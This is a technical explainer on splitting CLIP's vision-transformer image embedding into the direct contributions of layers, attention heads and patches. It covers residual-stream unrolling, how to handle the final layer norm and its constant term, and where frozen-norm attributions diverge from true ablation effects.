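# Decomposing CLIP image embeddings into the direct effects of layers, attention heads and image patches

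## How CLIP turns an image into an embedding

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI published in 2021. It turns a picture or text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and gives similar vectors to pictures and texts that belong together. A program can compare a photograph with a sentence by simple arithmetic on their vectors. Other researchers have built image classifiers, segmentation tools and image generators on these vectors.

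The most studied versions of CLIP compute the image vector with a vision transformer, a network of a dozen or more blocks in which every layer adds its output to a running sum. The image vector is the final sum after a normalization and a matrix multiplication, so it should be possible to split it into the contributions of each layer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, and further split the contributions by attention head and image patch.

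### Training on images and their captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. For breadth, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 query terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. They first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word, but this scaled badly, since many different captions would suit the same picture. They then tried the easier task of matching a batch of images to a batch of texts. In their comparison, replacing word prediction with matching made learning about four times as efficient.

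CLIP has two encoders for this, one for images and one for texts. Each ends in a linear projection (a multiplication by a learned matrix) into the same vector space, the joint space. The vector that the image encoder outputs there is the image's embedding. Cosine similarity measures how well an image $I$ and a text $t$ match:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

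Here $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders, and the angle brackets are the inner product. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which does not depend on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A training batch held 32,768 pairs, which makes a grid of over a billion image-text similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, $N$ for the number of pairs, and $\tau$ for a scaling factor that the network also learns (the "temperature"). The loss is

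$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right text for image $i$, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the right image for text $i$. Lowering the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs in the batch apart, which is why the loss is called "contrastive". The loss depends only on angles between whole vectors, so it does not constrain how the image encoder assembles its vector from parts. Any division of labour among the layers therefore develops during training without being prescribed by the loss.

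### Classifying an image by the nearest text

A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories without labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each category name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each resulting sentence into a vector. The predicted category is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

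The template gives context to labels that are ambiguous on their own. "Crane" could mean a bird or a machine (ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 categories, contains both), and "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that the template alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

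For a given image, the length of the embedding is the same in every comparison, so it doesn't affect which category wins. The winner is the category whose text vector, scaled to length one, has the largest inner product with the embedding. The inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so if the embedding is a sum of terms, each term's inner product with the text vector for "crane" or "boxer" is its contribution to that category's score, and these contributions add up to the whole score.

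### From patches to a single vector

Radford and colleagues trained some older convolutional image encoders and some vision transformers. The decomposition concerns the vision transformers, whose design they took almost unchanged from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020).

The vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of $H\times W$ pixels gives $HW/p^2$ patches if each patch is $p$ pixels wide, so an image 224 pixels square with $p=14$ gives 256 patches. A learned matrix turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the network adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's position to produce a patch token. The network also adds a class token to the sequence, a learned vector of the same size that starts out identical for every image. CLIP normalizes all these vectors once before the first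 block, a small change from the original vision transformer.

Then come $L$ blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). In the size that Dosovitskiy and colleagues call Large, $L$ is 24, $d$ is 1,024, and every attention layer has 16 heads; their Base model has 12 blocks and their Huge model 32. Let $Z^l$ be the table of all token vectors after block $l$, with one column per token. A block makes two additions to it:

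$$\hat Z^{l}=Z^{l-1}+\mathrm{MSA}^l\big(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})\big),\qquad Z^{l}=\hat Z^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\mathrm{LN}(\hat Z^{l})\big)$$

MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the attention layer, and LN is a layer norm. (Each layer norm has its own learned parameters; the formula omits the indices.) Each layer computes an output from the current table and adds it to the table instead of overwriting it. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream when it takes the current sum as input, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

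An attention head moves information between tokens. For each receiving token, the head computes a query vector from that token and a key vector from every token in the image, then gives each token a weight based on how well its key matches the query. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies each token by a learned matrix, averages the results using the weights, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the receiving token's residual stream. All heads in a layer do this in parallel, and their outputs add together.

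An MLP moves nothing between tokens. It takes one token at a time and applies two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them.

A layer norm rescales a single token vector $x$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$ itself, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

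After the last block the network discards every patch token and keeps the class token. It applies the final layer norm and then the projection matrix $P$, which carries the vector from the transformer's $d$ dimensions into the joint space (from 1,024 to 768, in the Large model):

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\;\mathrm{LN}\big([Z^L]_{\text{cls}}\big)$$

The class token starts out the same for every image, and MLPs process each token separately, so everything the embedding holds about a particular image must have entered the class token through an attention head. Only the final layer norm keeps this formula from being a plain sum, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the vector being decomposed. Holding them fixed at their measured values makes the formula a plain sum.

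### Direct, indirect and total effect

The embedding can be written as a sum, but its terms are not entirely separate causes, because a later layer computes its output from a running sum that already contains the outputs of earlier layers.

A simple example is a network with two layers and a residual stream of a single number. The stream starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 3, which makes 4. Layer 2 reads the 4 and adds half of it, which makes 6. What happens if someone deletes layer 1's contribution of 3?

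If layer 2's contribution stays at 2, the output drops from 6 to 3. This change of −3 is the direct effect, which reaches the output through the residual stream without passing through a later layer. If layer 2 runs again on the altered stream, its input is 1 and it adds only 0.5, so the output drops from 6 to 1.5. This change of −4.5 is the total effect. The indirect effect is the change of −1.5 in layer 2's contribution, which fell from 2 to 0.5.

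In symbols, let the stream start at $z$, let layer 1 write $a$, and let layer 2 write $f(z+a)$. Replacing $a$ by $a'$ changes the output by

$$\underbrace{(a'-a)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{f(z+a')-f(z+a)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

and the whole expression is the total effect. When $a'$ is zero, the direct effect is simply layer 1's own term with a minus sign. The indirect effect can have either sign, depending on what layer 2 does:

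| What layer 2 adds | Intact output | Direct effect of deleting layer 1's term | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what it reads | 6 | −3 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Minus half of what it reads | 2 | −3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Minus all of what it reads | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Layer 1's direct effect, its term in the sum, is the same in every row, even though layer 1 makes no difference to the output in the bottom row.

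McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a toy model much like that bottom row. They found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they disabled an attention layer, later layers changed their outputs and made up for part of the loss. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) still measures this compensation separately, layer by layer and head by head. The opposite mismatch can also occur. Layer 1 may write along a direction that $P$ maps to zero, so it has no direct effect on the embedding, while layer 2 depends on that direction.

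The three terms come from the statistical study of causes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, gives the example of a drug that acts on a disease and also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which acts on the disease as well. The drug's direct effect is the change in the disease when a patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. These comparisons are mostly thought experiments in medicine, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but they are routine with a neural network because one can run the same input twice and change a single number.

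Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models to trace gender bias through neurons and attention heads. They change a word in the input and treat the component under study as the mediator. The CLIP decomposition fits the usage of McGrath and colleagues, who change the component itself and treat the layers after it as the mediator.

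### Where the method comes from

The habit of reading a transformer as a sum goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of small language models at the AI company Anthropic. They described the residual stream as a channel that does no processing of its own and merely accumulates what the layers write. They also showed that the standard recipe for an attention layer, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, gives exactly the same answer as letting every head write separately and adding up. By multiplying out the layers of a model they could write its output as a sum over paths from input to output. Their models were toys, with two layers at most and no MLPs, and their equations ignored layer norms. (For the general idea of unrolling a residual network into a sum, McGrath and colleagues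 credit work by Veit and others from 2016, which was about image classifiers.)

Gandelsman and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP in October 2023 and gave a talk on it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in May 2024. They studied three vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP. These were full-sized models with MLPs and layer norms, all trained on the 2 billion image-text pairs of the LAION-2B dataset. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the pairs, so OpenCLIP is related to the original through its training data as well as its design.

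CLIP suits this treatment unusually well because its output and every term in the sum are vectors in the joint space. Anyone can therefore compare a term with any sentence, just as they would compare a whole image. In a language model, the output is a score for each word in a fixed vocabulary, so a layer's term is a set of adjustments to those scores. Gandelsman and colleagues study what each layer, head and patch adds to CLIP's final vector through its own write to the class token's residual stream. They consider only these direct effects and set aside the indirect ones.

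## Writing the embedding as a sum over layers

The embedding is computed only from the class token's final state, so the derivation follows that token's column of the token table from its starting value to its state after the last block. Each residual update adds a layer's output to this column, so the final state is the starting value plus the sum of those outputs. The step from this sum to the embedding needs more care because it includes the final layer norm.

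### Unrolling the residual updates

Let $a^l$ and $m^l$ be the vectors that the attention layer and the MLP of block $l$ add to the class token:

$$a^l=\big[\mathrm{MSA}^l(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1}))\big]_{\text{cls}},\qquad m^l=\big[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\mathrm{LN}(\hat Z^{l}))\big]_{\text{cls}}$$

The two residual updates of the block then collapse into one line:

$$[Z^l]_{\text{cls}}=[Z^{l-1}]_{\text{cls}}+a^l+m^l$$

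The same line holds for block $l-1$, block $l-2$ and so on. Substitute each into the next, all the way down to the first block, and every intermediate state disappears. Write $e$ for the initial class token $[Z^0]_{\text{cls}}$ and $x$ for its final state $[Z^L]_{\text{cls}}$:

$$x=e+\sum_{l=1}^{L}a^l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^l$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so the projection $P$ can go inside:

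$$Px=Pe+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pa^l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pm^l$$

This is the layer sum of Gandelsman and colleagues. It has $2L+1$ terms, or 25 for the Base model, 49 for Large and 65 for Huge.

This derivation is exact, even though the network is nonlinear, because the sum takes each layer's output as given. Finding those outputs still requires running the network on the image. The layer norms inside the blocks don't make the sum any less exact, because they act on a layer's input and the sum uses only its output.

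The initial class token is the same for every image, so the term $Pe$ contains no information about the picture, and all image-specific information is in the other $2L$ terms.

(A warning for anyone who reads the original: the equations of Gandelsman and colleagues number the layers from 1 to $L$, but their tables of attention heads start from 0. The head they label L23.H10 is therefore in the last layer of the 24-layer model.)

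People who study language models use the same sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it with the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each word, in the place of $P$. They also give a small example that helps to show how the layer sum relates to the sum over paths that Elhage and colleagues wrote down. Take two attention layers, with no MLPs or layer norms, and let each layer simply multiply what it reads by a matrix, $A_1$ or $A_2$. Multiplying everything out gives

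$$x=e+A_1e+A_2e+A_2A_1e$$

Of the four paths from input to output, one skips both layers, two go through a single layer, and one goes through both. The layer sum has only three terms, $e$, $A_1e$ and $A_2(e+A_1e)$, because the layer 2 term includes both the path through layer 2 alone and the path through layer 1 and then layer 2.

The layer sum assigns every path to the last layer it passes through, so a late layer is credited with whatever it relays from earlier ones. Grouping the paths this way keeps the number of terms manageable, since 24 attention layers alone would give $2^{24}$ paths, almost 17 million. Real MLPs also can't be multiplied out into separate paths like this.

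### Putting back the final layer norm

The embedding is $P\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$, not $Px$. Gandelsman and colleagues leave the final layer norm out of their main equations to keep them short and deal with it in an appendix. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), a later audit of the Large OpenCLIP model, introduces its method with the same sum, again without the final layer norm.

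Taken literally, the short form gives a vector that points in a different direction from the embedding. The layer norm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias, and each of these can turn the vector. (Dividing by the standard deviation would be harmless on its own, since cosine similarity ignores length.)

With the layer norm written out, the embedding is

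$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\left(\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf 1}{s}+\beta\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is the vector whose entries are all 1, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$.

The mean can be subtracted from each term of $x$ separately, because the mean of a sum of vectors is the sum of their means. Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication by $C=\mathrm{Id}-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. Ferrando and colleagues, following work by Brody and others from 2023, describe this geometrically as projecting $x$ onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the result to length $\sqrt d$, which is 32 in the Large model.

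The trouble is in that division. If the class token's final state were twice as long, a linear function would return a result twice as long, but the layer norm returns the same result as before (apart from the tiny $\epsilon$), because the standard deviation has doubled as well. Nor can anyone divide the standard deviation up among the layers. For a sum of terms $x_1,\dots,x_n$, its square is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\sum_j x_j\Big)=\sum_j\sigma^2(x_j)+2\sum_{j<k}\mathrm{cov}(x_j,x_k)$$

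where the covariance of two terms is large when their entries rise and fall together. The covariances belong to pairs of layers. If an attention layer and an MLP write along the same direction, they raise the standard deviation by more than the two would separately, and there is no fact about which of them caused the excess.

To solve this problem, we can run the image through the network once, record the values of $\mu$ and $s$ at the final layer norm, and then treat them as constants instead of functions of the input. The result is called the frozen layer norm. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this method on a small transformer that plays legal moves in the board game Othello. They point out that only the standard deviation needs to be held constant, and that doing so does not change the computed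 result. Ferrando and colleagues credit the observation to Kobayashi and others in 2021.

With $s$ fixed, the multiplications by $\gamma$ and $1/s$ merge into the projection. Let $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ be the matrix that multiplies a vector by $\gamma$ entry by entry, and define

$$P_I=\frac1s\,P\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma),\qquad k_I=P\beta-\mu P_I\mathbf 1$$

The embedding is then $P_Ix+k_I$. Putting in the sum for $x$ gives the full decomposition:

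$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P_Ie+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P_Ia^l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P_Im^l+k_I$$

This equation is exact for the given image, up to rounding error, because the frozen values are the ones the layer norm computed for that image. The right-hand side repeats the original calculation in a different order.

The subscript $I$ indicates that $P_I$ and $k_I$ are specific to one image. The layer norm's mean and standard deviation vary between images, so no single linear map works for all of them. The sum is also exact only when all its terms are kept. If a term is deleted, recomputing the layer norm would give a new mean and standard deviation, so the frozen values would be slightly wrong.

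The same number $s$ divides every layer's term, so within one image it does not affect whether layer 22 contributes more than layer 23 to the score for "crane". It does affect comparisons between images, because the same write to the residual stream contributes less to the embedding when the final class token has a larger standard deviation. For this reason, $P_Ie$ varies in length from image to image, although its direction never changes.

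To get terms that add up to the cosine similarity instead of the inner product with the text vector, a user can also freeze the length of the embedding. This length is another nonlinear function of the whole sum, but it is a single number once the network has run, so dividing every term by it keeps the sum exact.

### An example with three terms

A residual stream with four entries is enough to show all this in numbers. Let $\gamma$ be 1 in every entry, $\beta$ be 0, and ignore $\epsilon$. There is one block, so the class token's final state is the sum of three vectors:

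| Term | Vector | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial class token $e$ | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Attention output $a$ | (2, 1, −1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| MLP output $m$ | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sum $x$ | (3, 3, −1, −1) | 1 | 2 |

The three means, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to 1, which is the mean of $x$. The standard deviations add up to 2.69, but the standard deviation of $x$ is 2. The layer norm subtracts 1 from each entry of $x$ and divides by 2, which gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$.

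Suppose one row of the projection matrix is $(1,0,-1,0)$. That row subtracts the third entry from the first, so the corresponding coordinate of the embedding is $1-(-1)=2$. To find out where the 2 comes from, apply the row to each term and divide by the frozen standard deviation:

$$e:\ \frac{1-0}{2}=0.5\qquad a:\ \frac{2-(-1)}{2}=1.5\qquad m:\ \frac{0-0}{2}=0$$

The contributions are 0.5, 1.5 and 0, which add up to 2, as they should. The attention layer contributes three quarters of the total. The MLP contributes nothing because its output is nonzero only in the second entry, where this row has a zero. Subtracting the mean from every entry of a vector doesn't change the result, because the row's entries add up to zero.

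For most rows, the terms alone don't add up to the embedding's coordinate. The row $(1,0,0,0)$ picks out the first entry, where the embedding's coordinate is 1. Applying the row to the terms and dividing by 2 gives 0.5, 1 and 0, which add up to 1.5. The missing $-0.5$ is the constant $k_I$ along this row, which equals minus the mean divided by the standard deviation. Where to put this constant in the decomposition is a choice.

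Applying an ordinary layer norm to each term separately, with a freshly computed mean and standard deviation, gives the wrong total. In the example, the values along the same row become 1.41, 1.34 and −0.58, which add up to 2.18, more than twice the true value. A fresh layer norm rescales every term to the same length, so a layer that wrote almost nothing appears as large as the one that contributed most. TransformerLens, a software library for analyzing the internals of language models, has a function for this step. Its manual page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, explains that the function uses the stored scale because the scale is a property of the entire residual stream.

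### Sharing out the constant

The decomposition contains one vector, $k_I$, that no layer produced. A user can leave it as a separate term, but most users want the layers' terms alone to add up to the embedding, so $k_I$ has to be divided among those terms. Any set of shares that adds up to one gives an exact sum, so exactness doesn't determine which shares are right.

Gandelsman and colleagues divide the constant equally among the attention terms and give none to the initial class token or the MLPs. They split the attention output into one piece for each combination of layer, head and token. The Large model has 24 layers, 16 heads and 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token), so each piece gets 1/98,688 of the constant and each attention layer gets 1/24.

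Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, also use equal shares but give one to every term of the layer sum. The Large model has 49 terms, so each attention layer and each MLP gets 1/49.

The alternative to equal shares is to centre each term on its own mean. The constant has two parts, after all, and one of them does come from the layers. The part with $\mu$ is there because the layer norm subtracts the mean of $x$, and that mean is the sum of the means of the terms. Charging each layer for the mean that it brought in gives

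$$\text{contribution of layer output } v \;=\; P_I\,(v-\bar v\,\mathbf 1)$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of the entries of $v$. The source code of the same library, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, does this for single neurons. It subtracts from each neuron's write the mean of that write and divides by the stored scale. For models with RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that never subtracts a mean, the code skips the subtraction.

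In the example, the three rules divide up the first entry like this:

| Rule for the row (1, 0, 0, 0) | $e$ | $a$ | $m$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all terms | 1/3 | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Equal shares for attention terms only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Each term centred on its own mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |

With equal shares for all terms, each of the three loses a third of 0.5, or 1/6. With shares for attention only, the single attention term loses the full 0.5, which halves it. With own-mean centring, the initial class token loses nothing, because its mean is zero, and the other two terms lose 0.25 each. The terms add up to 1 under all three rules, but the choice of rule changes whether the attention layer contributed more than the initial class token, and whether the MLP lowered the coordinate or had no effect on it.

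To see whether there is any reason to prefer one of them, suppose the MLP adds 4 to all four entries of its normal output, so that $m$ becomes $(4,6,4,4)$. The sum becomes $(7,7,3,3)$, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The layer norm again returns $(1,1,-1,-1)$, so the embedding doesn't change. In a deeper network, adding the same number to every entry wouldn't affect later layers either, because each of them reads the residual stream through its own layer norm.

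| Rule, after the uniform write by the MLP | $e$ | $a$ | $m$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all terms | −1/3 | 1/6 | 7/6 | 1 |
| Equal shares for attention terms only | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Each term centred on its own mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |

With equal shares for all terms, the MLP's contribution has gone from the smallest to the largest, and the initial class token's contribution has become negative. With shares for attention only, the attention layer's contribution to the coordinate appears to have gone from positive to strongly negative. Both changes are artefacts of how the shares are assigned. Own-mean centring gives the same result as before, which is a good reason to prefer it, because a measure of a layer's contribution shouldn't be affected by something that makes no difference to the network.

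Subtracting each term's own mean and then applying a row of the projection gives the same numbers as centring the row and applying it to the raw terms. For example, the row $(1,0,0,0)$ has a mean of 1/4, so its centred version is $(\tfrac34,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$. Applying this to $e$, $a$ and $m$ and dividing by 2 gives 0.5, 0.75 and −0.25. In matrix form, this means replacing $P_I$ with $P_IC$ once, where $C$ is the centring matrix. Every row then has a mean of zero, like $(1,0,-1,0)$, so the terms themselves don't need centring.

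One advantage of equal shares is that they preserve the difference between any two terms, so the constant can't reorder them. Splitting the constant equally among the attention layers alone preserves the differences between those layers, which Gandelsman and colleagues go on to study, but not the difference between an attention layer and an MLP.

How far the rules disagree on a real model depends on the image and on the text. For a text vector $t$, moving a layer's output $v$ from equal shares among $n$ terms to own-mean centring changes its contribution by

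$$\Big(\frac{\mu}{n}-\bar v\Big)\,\langle t,P_I\mathbf 1\rangle$$

The change is zero if the layer's mean is exactly average, or if the text vector is perpendicular to $P_I\mathbf 1$. Both factors are easy to compute, so a user can check how much the choice matters.

The remaining part, the bias $P\beta$, is the same for every image and doesn't come from any layer, so own-mean centring doesn't help here. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) keeps the bias separate when it splits the output of a layer norm at the start of a transformer into parts from the token's content, its position and the bias. The same could be done at the end of CLIP, where the inner product of $P\beta$ with a category's text vector adds the same amount to that category's score for every image.

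### The constant is different for every image

Peng and colleagues use the layer sum as the first step of a method that keeps CLIP from guessing an object from its background. Their appendix derives the sum carefully, block by block, and then makes a slip about the constant. They write it as

$$\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta$$

The paper calls the term it subtracts before the projection "image-independent", but this term includes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the mean and standard deviation of the class token's final state. Unlike $\beta$, these depend on the image, because that state contains the information the network has extracted from the image.

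In the example, the constant changes with the image. For the image above, it was −0.5 in every entry. Suppose a second image produces the attention output $(1,0,0,-1)$ and an MLP output of zero. With the same initial class token, the sum is $(2,0,0,-2)$, its mean is 0, and the constant is 0. In a real model, the constant moves along a straight line in the joint space as the image changes. The line passes through $P\beta$ in the fixed direction $P\gamma$, and the constant's displacement from $P\beta$ is proportional to $\mu/s$.

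Peng and colleagues conclude from the supposed independence that the shift changes neither cosine similarities nor zero-shot decisions. Dividing up the constant does leave both unchanged, but simply because the total stays the same however the constant is divided. The constant itself can change both, even if it is the same for every image, because adding a fixed vector to an embedding can turn it towards one text and away from another.

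For example, let $P$ be the identity matrix and take two categories with the unit-length text vectors $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,-0.71,-0.71)$. The true embedding is $(1,1,-1,-1)$, so the scores are 1 and 1.41, and the second category has the higher score. Without the constant, the vector is $(1.5,1.5,-0.5,-0.5)$, the scores are 1.5 and 0.71, and the first category has the higher score.

The slip is harmless as long as the code computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each image. A user who believed it might compute the constant once and reuse it, and then the terms would not add up to the embedding for any other image. Before averaging terms over a dataset, the code must likewise apply each image's own scale and add each term's share of that image's constant.

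## What the frozen layer norm gets wrong

The decomposition is unreliable for predicting how the embedding would change without a given layer. Removing a term changes the standard deviation that the final layer norm divides by, which rescales every remaining term.

### Removing a term from the example

In the three-term example, the row $(1,0,-1,0)$ gave a score of 2, of which the attention layer contributed 1.5 and the MLP nothing.

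Without the attention output, the state is $(1,2,0,-1)$, and the row gives 1 before the division. Dividing by the frozen standard deviation of 2 gives 0.5, which is the old score minus the attention layer's 1.5. But the new state's standard deviation is only 1.12, so recomputing the layer norm would give a score of 0.894.

The MLP's output has no component along this row, so removing it doesn't change the score under the frozen norm. But the output adds to the standard deviation, so if the norm is recomputed without it, the divisor falls to 1.66 and the score rises to 2.41.

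| Term removed | Standard deviation of the rest | Score, frozen norm | Score, recomputed norm | Loss, frozen | Loss, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial class token $e$ | 1.58 | 1.5 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Attention output $a$ | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| MLP output $m$ | 1.66 | 2 | 2.41 | 0 | −0.41 |

The losses computed with the frozen layer norm add up to the score of 2. Recomputing the layer norm gives the correct loss for each removal, but those losses add up to 0.80, so they don't decompose the score.

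For a row $r$ whose entries add up to zero, a removed term $c$ and a new divisor $s'$, the recomputed loss is

$$\frac{r\cdot x}{s}-\frac{r\cdot(x-c)}{s'}=\underbrace{\frac{r\cdot c}{s}}_{\text{frozen contribution}}-\underbrace{r\cdot(x-c)\left(\frac1{s'}-\frac1s\right)}_{\text{error}}$$

The error depends on the score of the *other* terms and on how much the divisor changes, but not on $c$'s own component along the row. The MLP can therefore have a contribution of zero and a real effect of −0.41.

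There is a case for freezing anyway. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, point out that the layer norm amplifies whatever is left after a removal, which hides part of the loss and makes the removed component look less important than it was. They therefore hold the divisor constant when they compute gradients. In the example, 1.5 is the attention layer's share of the intact score, and 1.11 is how far the score would fall without it. Both are legitimate quantities, and the mistake is to report the first as if it were the second. (Both also leave the outputs of later layers as they were; compensation by those layers is a separate problem.)

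### The size of the error in a language model

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They ran 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) through it and computed each attention head's effect on the score of the correct next token in two ways. The first was the frozen contribution. For the second, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, reran the final layer norm, and took the difference in the score.

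The average absolute gap between the two was 49.07% of the average absolute size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval 29.92% to 66.10%). This is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't mean that each head is off by half. Baroni and colleagues chose this ratio because they saw no consistent proportion between error and effect across samples. The formula above gives a reason to expect none, since the error comes from the other terms.

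The formula also gives a reason for some caution about the 49%. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Changing the divisor rescales this shared offset along with everything else. Baroni and colleagues used the correct token's plain score rather than its lead over other tokens, so their figure includes any error in the offset, even though that error wouldn't change the model's predictions.

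They also made a version of GPT-2 Small without layer norms. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one layer norm at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. The error in that version was 0%, as it must be, because the two calculations are the same when the divisor is constant. A control model that got the same extra training but kept its layer norms had an error of 57.85%, so the extra training alone did not remove the error.

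### Small terms do not have small errors

One might hope that the error disappears for a single head or patch, because removing something tiny barely moves the divisor. It does shrink, but so does the contribution, and the ratio of the two need not improve. If someone removes a small fraction of a term $c$, the score falls at the rate

$$\frac{r\cdot c}{s}-\frac{r\cdot x}{s}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,c)}{s^2}$$

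per unit of that fraction. The first part is the frozen contribution, and the second is the effect through the divisor. Both are proportional to $c$.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, analysed this trade-off for a fast method of estimating the effect of swapping a component's output for its value on a different input. The method uses the gradient, which gives the best linear approximation near the original value. In a toy model that only divides a vector by its length, they compared the estimates with and without freezing the layer norm's divisor to the true result.

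Suppose the original vector is $(1,0)$, which the toy model leaves unchanged. If the replacement is $(1.1,0)$, the true output is still $(1,0)$. The gradient also gives $(1,0)$, while the frozen divisor gives $(1.1,0)$. If the replacement is $(0,1)$, the true output is $(0,1)$. The frozen divisor gives exactly this because the length hasn't changed, while the gradient gives $(1,1)$. In general, the error of the frozen version is the change in length. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing helps when the old and new vectors have similar lengths or point in quite different directions (more than 60 degrees apart, with some exceptions for long replacements), and that it mostly hurts when the replacement is close to the original.

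A single head usually writes only a small part of the residual stream, and freezing the layer norm tends to do worse for small parts. Kramár and colleagues based this on analysis and left the experiment to others. Baroni and colleagues later ran a similar test on 480 prompts and found that gradient estimates of swaps in the residual stream were no more accurate in the model without layer norms than in the control. But those swaps also pass through attention layers and MLPs, whose own nonlinearities can outweigh the effect of the norm, whereas a direct effect passes through the final layer norm alone.

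Using the gradient for CLIP would mean giving up contributions that add up to the score. In the three-term example, the formula for the rate gives 0 for the initial class token, 0.5 for the attention layer and −0.5 for the MLP. These must add up to zero because shrinking all three terms by the same fraction leaves the layer norm's output unchanged. The same is true of any set of numbers that correctly predicts small changes, so it can't also add up to the score, as the frozen contributions do, unless the score is zero.

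### Why CLIP's rankings are better protected

The 49% figure does not apply to CLIP's zero-shot classification, because cosine similarity ignores the embedding's length. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result.

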